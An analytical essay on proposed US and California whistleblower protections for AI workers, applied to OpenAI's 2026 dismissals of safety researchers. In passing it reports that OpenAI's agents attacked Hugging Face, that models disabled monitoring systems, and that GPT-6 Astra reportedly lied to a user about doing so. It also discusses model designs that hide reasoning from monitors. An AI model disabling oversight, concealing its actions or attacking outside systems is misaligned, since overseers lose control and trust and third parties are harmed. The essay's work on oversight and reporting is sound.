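Gitau and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers' immigration status, which pay cannot do. Many AI researchers need an employer to sponsor their stay in the United States. A dismissed engineer on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, but the bill lets her go to court only after 180 days. The proposal would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending.

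They also ask for court orders that would let employees keep their jobs during a case. The bill offers somewhat more protection here than they suggest, because the aviation procedures it borrows already let the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. However, courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley.

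### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical" protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. The amendment's main advantage therefore seems to be that Congress treats the defence bill as essential, which gives amendments attached to it a much better chance of becoming law.

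The Great American AI Act would make a bigger change. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before it is formally introduced. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft takes provisions from several bipartisan bills, including some on whistleblowers. The table compares its whistleblower section, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, with S. 1792.

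| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and independent contractors | Covered | Covered |
| Violations | Federal law, if related to AI | Federal AI law |
| Security lapses that break no law | Covered, if they could allow theft of advanced AI | Not covered |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered, if the employer fails to respond appropriately | Not covered |
| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
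| State law | No provision displacing it | Displaces laws on model development for three years |

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the lack of effective whistleblower protections a serious defect in the draft. He thinks a federal right to report violations adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. That is true for most employees but not for the red-teamer. The draft would require large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so failing to run a test promised in one would become a federal violation. The draft would therefore protect reports A and B better than S. 1792 would on its own, but it would not protect report C. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to add protection for reports of danger.

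The draft could also remove protections that staff already have. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not laws that apply generally. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", including their whistleblower standards, but also states that the draft would preserve general labour and workplace protections.

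Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive, as would the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois. SB 53's protections are harder to classify because they are in California's Labor Code but apply only to frontier developers. Bullock expects courts to ask whether a state law functions mainly to regulate development. California could argue that a company can obey a ban on firing whistleblowers without changing how it trains or tests a model. A developer could reply that the ban is part of a law written specifically for frontier AI, and that the draft's sponsors meant to replace the whole law.

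If the developer won, covered employees would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the right to an anonymous channel with monthly updates. The summary of the federal draft includes no replacement for either. Even if SB 53's ban on retaliation survived, a developer could argue that it no longer had to follow the state's safety framework rules, which would leave staff with fewer state-law violations to report.

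### Progress in Congress

The groups sent their June 2025 letter to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for S. 1792. A coalition wrote again in December 2025, this time both supporting the bill and opposing federal preemption. A year after the June letter, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both the Senate and House versions as "Introduced".

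In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. Legal 500 reports the attempt without naming an objector, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. There is no public sign that it has passed since.

The defence bill has moved further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June and released the text on 16 June (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*). The Congressional Record lists other Grassley amendments to the bill as "ordered to lie on the table". For newly submitted amendments, this means the Senate can consider them later, not that it has rejected them. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have become law.

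Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split the Great American AI Act into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, as the core of the draft's rules on frontier AI. Saxena's account of that bill covers safety plans, incident reports and outside audits but does not mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear whether the draft's whistleblower section survived. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December.

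The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

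## The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least four people who worked on safety. Congress had not passed any of these bills by then, so any legal protection those people had came from existing law, most likely California's. OpenAI denies that it dismissed any of them for raising concerns, and all four reject the reasons it gave.

### The executive who opposed a launch

Around January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

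Someone who raises a safety concern can also mistreat a colleague, and a company must be able to act on the colleague's complaint. But a company that wants to get rid of a critic can pursue a weak complaint it would otherwise have dropped.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect the executive's objection only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. Saying only that the product was unwise would not qualify. SB 53 would help her only if she had warned of a catastrophic risk or a breach of that act. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, so OpenAI could argue that it did not cover an objection she made in 2025.

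If her objection was protected, the order of events would matter a great deal. OpenAI would have a strong defence if the colleague's complaint came before her objection to the launch, and if the company had dismissed other executives for similar conduct. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI had left the complaint alone for months and acted on it only after she objected.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

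OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo cited a person with knowledge of the situation who said the company fired the two for allegedly leaking information. They could not establish what information had supposedly been leaked.

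Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithms against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for sharing it. As for the leak, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

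If he remembers the HR warning correctly, it would be unusually direct evidence that OpenAI punished him for going to the board. But he would still have needed a law that protected the memo. Weak security was not necessarily illegal in 2024, so section 1102.5 might not have covered him. Under SB 53, someone in his position could now report that a large developer had broken a security promise in its published framework. The proposed federal bill might cover such a memo even if the company had broken no law.

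### The leak inquiry of September 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on the "chain of thought", the working notes a model writes as it reasons through a problem. Wang was a co-author. They argued that developers should preserve these notes because they let people see how a model makes decisions.

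*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, recounts what happened next. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

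By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

Greenblatt also helped investigate OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let the evaluation organisation METR conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help it read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff could therefore discuss both the approved investigation and the design of future models with Greenblatt.

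On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found Signal chats with him on some of the phones, and the chats were set to delete messages automatically.

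About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three say they never shared any with anyone outside OpenAI.

### What each side says

| | Concern, and where they raised it | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
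|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, and said internally that METR would get too little access | The way he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Proposed to colleagues, a board member and a senior executive that companies keep models' reasoning visible | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
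| Wang | Signed a public letter calling for slower AI development | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, and opened one sensitive email by mistake |

All three also say they warned colleagues inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to understand or control. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, says the company originally gave her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she reported the mistake immediately and did not share what was in the email.

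On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to board members and the company's safety committees. In it they denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives.

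OpenAI's first statement accused three unnamed people of violating its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The company replied to the letter on 9 October, in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

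OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company, accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to say more. But Korbak says he got no details in private either, and nothing in writing.

The public reasons for the firings are also hard to reconcile. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing the email, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. Korbak says the stated reason was his communication with METR, but OpenAI's comments in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) did not connect the firings to METR. OpenAI could be distinguishing between having access and misusing it, or between talking to METR and using Signal to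 do so. The spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings.

According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the firings were just the result of a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep. If they were, a retaliation claim would be harder to win.

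### What followed

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November.

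The letter also describes an internal warning that seems to have failed. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that OpenAI needed to test quickly to keep its releases on schedule. If OpenAI had promised such monitoring in its SB 53 framework, the two employees could have reported a violation of state law to the attorney general.

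None of the three researchers had publicly filed a lawsuit by the end of October. It is unclear whether California's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up concerns these dismissals.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which it named in November as one of its four embedded assessors. Their worry about access was more justified. In an earlier pilot with METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI redacted some of the findings that METR could share, according to METR.

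### Whether the three made a report

Korbak and Balesni plainly raised concerns in the everyday sense, but it is less clear whether they made a report that SB 53 protects. Both were probably covered employees, because they helped investigate a loss of control over OpenAI's agents. Wang has a reasonable argument that she was covered too, because she worked on the safety team. It is harder to say whether their statements disclosed a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

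A proposal that all companies should avoid a type of design looks more like policy advice than a warning about a particular danger. Balesni has written publicly that he thinks AI is more than 10% likely to kill all humans. That shows he takes the danger seriously, but a court would want to know which OpenAI model might cause what kind of incident, and why.

A covered employee could turn the same worry into a stronger report. The Hans India notes that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems, and that in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. An employee who had seen the logs from that case could tell his manager that the model hides its actions, describe an attack it could carry out unseen, and estimate how many people that attack would hurt. He could also cite any promise in the company's framework to monitor its models.

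Balesni's choice of recipients would probably not defeat his claim, at least if the senior executive had authority over him. SB 53 does not expressly name board members, but he could argue that they have authority over everyone at the company. Wang's letter was public, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public. Telling the company about her own mistake with an email does not look like whistleblowing either.

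Section 1102.5 would cover their warnings only if they had reasonable cause to suspect a violation of law, and their public statements don't show that they alleged one. The section also protects people whom an employer merely suspects of reporting a violation to the government or to someone in charge, but OpenAI suspected the three of leaking to an outside researcher.

OpenAI's own policy is more generous. In it, the company encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research discussions, much as Korbak and Balesni say they did, and promises not to retaliate. Staff might not be able to enforce that promise in court.

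### Outside evaluators as recipients

METR is not a protected recipient under SB 53. It was investigating the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's permission, but it is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The same is true of Redwood Research. Section 1102.5 does not protect disclosures to either organization, for the same reason.

An evaluator is also not one of the outside authorities to which OpenAI's policy lets staff report. The employee's position therefore depends on whether the company authorised the conversation. If it did, he broke no confidentiality rule and needs no whistleblower protection. Without that authorisation, he probably broke a rule and has no reporting right to excuse him, however worried he was.

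If the engineer who wrote report C gives her test results to a METR researcher working in OpenAI's office, she is fairly safe as long as OpenAI has agreed to show METR those tests. If the results come from a model that METR is not allowed to see, OpenAI could fire her for disclosing them, and she would probably have no claim under SB 53. She would do better to warn her manager in writing first, since the act at least recognises managers as recipients.

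Two other sets of rules are a little more favourable. British law treats a disclosure to an outsider as one to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised, so a company's agreement with an evaluator could protect disclosures to that evaluator. Under the federal bill, an embedded evaluator might count as someone working at the company with authority to investigate, though an employer would surely argue that METR works for itself.

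### When the stated reason is a leak

If Korbak sued and a court accepted that his internal warnings were protected, he would need to show that they had contributed to his dismissal. If he did, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information.

His account of what the company told him might weaken his case. If OpenAI fired him only for how he talked to METR, the firing would not be illegal under SB 53 or section 1102.5, because METR is not a protected recipient. To win under those laws, he would have to prove his other claim, that OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

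The two reasons are difficult to separate because the suspected leak and the warnings concerned the same subject. Investigators trying to find out who told a reporter about a hard-to-monitor design would reasonably start with the staff who had objected to such designs. The objections would then have helped cause the inquiry, and the researchers could argue that their objections therefore contributed to its outcome.

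OpenAI would answer that the inquiry began with a newspaper leak, not with anyone's safety concerns, and that it fired the three for what the inquiry found. Its best evidence would be a message or file containing a secret, sent by one of them without permission. Proof that it treats everyone alike would be the next best. If 30 employees had used Signal to discuss work with outsiders and OpenAI fired only the three who had criticised its designs, it would struggle to show that it would have fired them without the criticism. If it had also fired people who had never raised a concern, its defence would be much stronger.

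The researchers would need copies of their warnings, with dates and recipients, and evidence that the people who fired them knew about the warnings. Balesni would want the message authorising him to talk to Greenblatt and the exact version of the proposal he shared. The letter says he removed sensitive details first, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and comparing the shared version with the original could show whether he did. Korbak would want OpenAI's instructions on what he could tell METR, and Wang would want her request to IT and her report of the email. Most of this is probably on OpenAI's computers, so the researchers might need a court order to get it.

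Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI cannot quote them to prove a leak, and the researchers cannot use them to show that they kept to permitted subjects. Their absence should hurt OpenAI more when it has to prove that it would have fired the researchers anyway. But OpenAI could try to persuade a court that the researchers deleted the messages to hide a breach. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

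### When talking to an evaluator is the job

OpenAI had assigned Korbak to explain its systems to METR, so he could not obey a confidentiality rule as most employees can, by not discussing his work with outsiders. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little to do its job. Both aims were reasonable, but they would conflict whenever METR asked a question that he could not answer honestly without revealing confidential information.

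Suppose an evaluator asks the company's contact why nobody noticed what a group of agents was planning. The true answer is that a new design makes the model write down less of its reasoning. Saying so would explain the incident, reveal a trade secret and warn of a danger at once. If the contact gives that answer, the company can call it a leak. If he keeps quiet, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that a monitoring program had a simple bug. If he has permission to answer but does so on Signal, he has broken a rule about channels but disclosed only what he was allowed to.

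Written rules would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and that its employees should share information with them except in certain categories. This protects employees who would otherwise have to guess what is allowed. But Anthropic excludes model architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak, and architectures were what worried the three OpenAI researchers. An Anthropic employee who thought a new architecture made a model impossible to monitor would have to tell someone other than METR.

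A better rule might let staff describe how a design affects safety without revealing the design itself. An employee could tell the evaluator that the new model writes down half as many of its reasoning steps as the old one, but not how the company built it. The rule should also name someone who can quickly approve a more detailed answer, and state that employees will not be fired for an honest misjudgement. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but it has published no standard for what counts as one when staff talk to an evaluator.

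The three asked OpenAI in their letter to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The protocols for OpenAI's new assessors cover discussions with employees, which may partly answer that request. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang fears staff will not tell the auditors "what's really going on". An evaluator might not notice if an employee left out a worrying result for fear of dismissal, because the employee could still answer every question truthfully.
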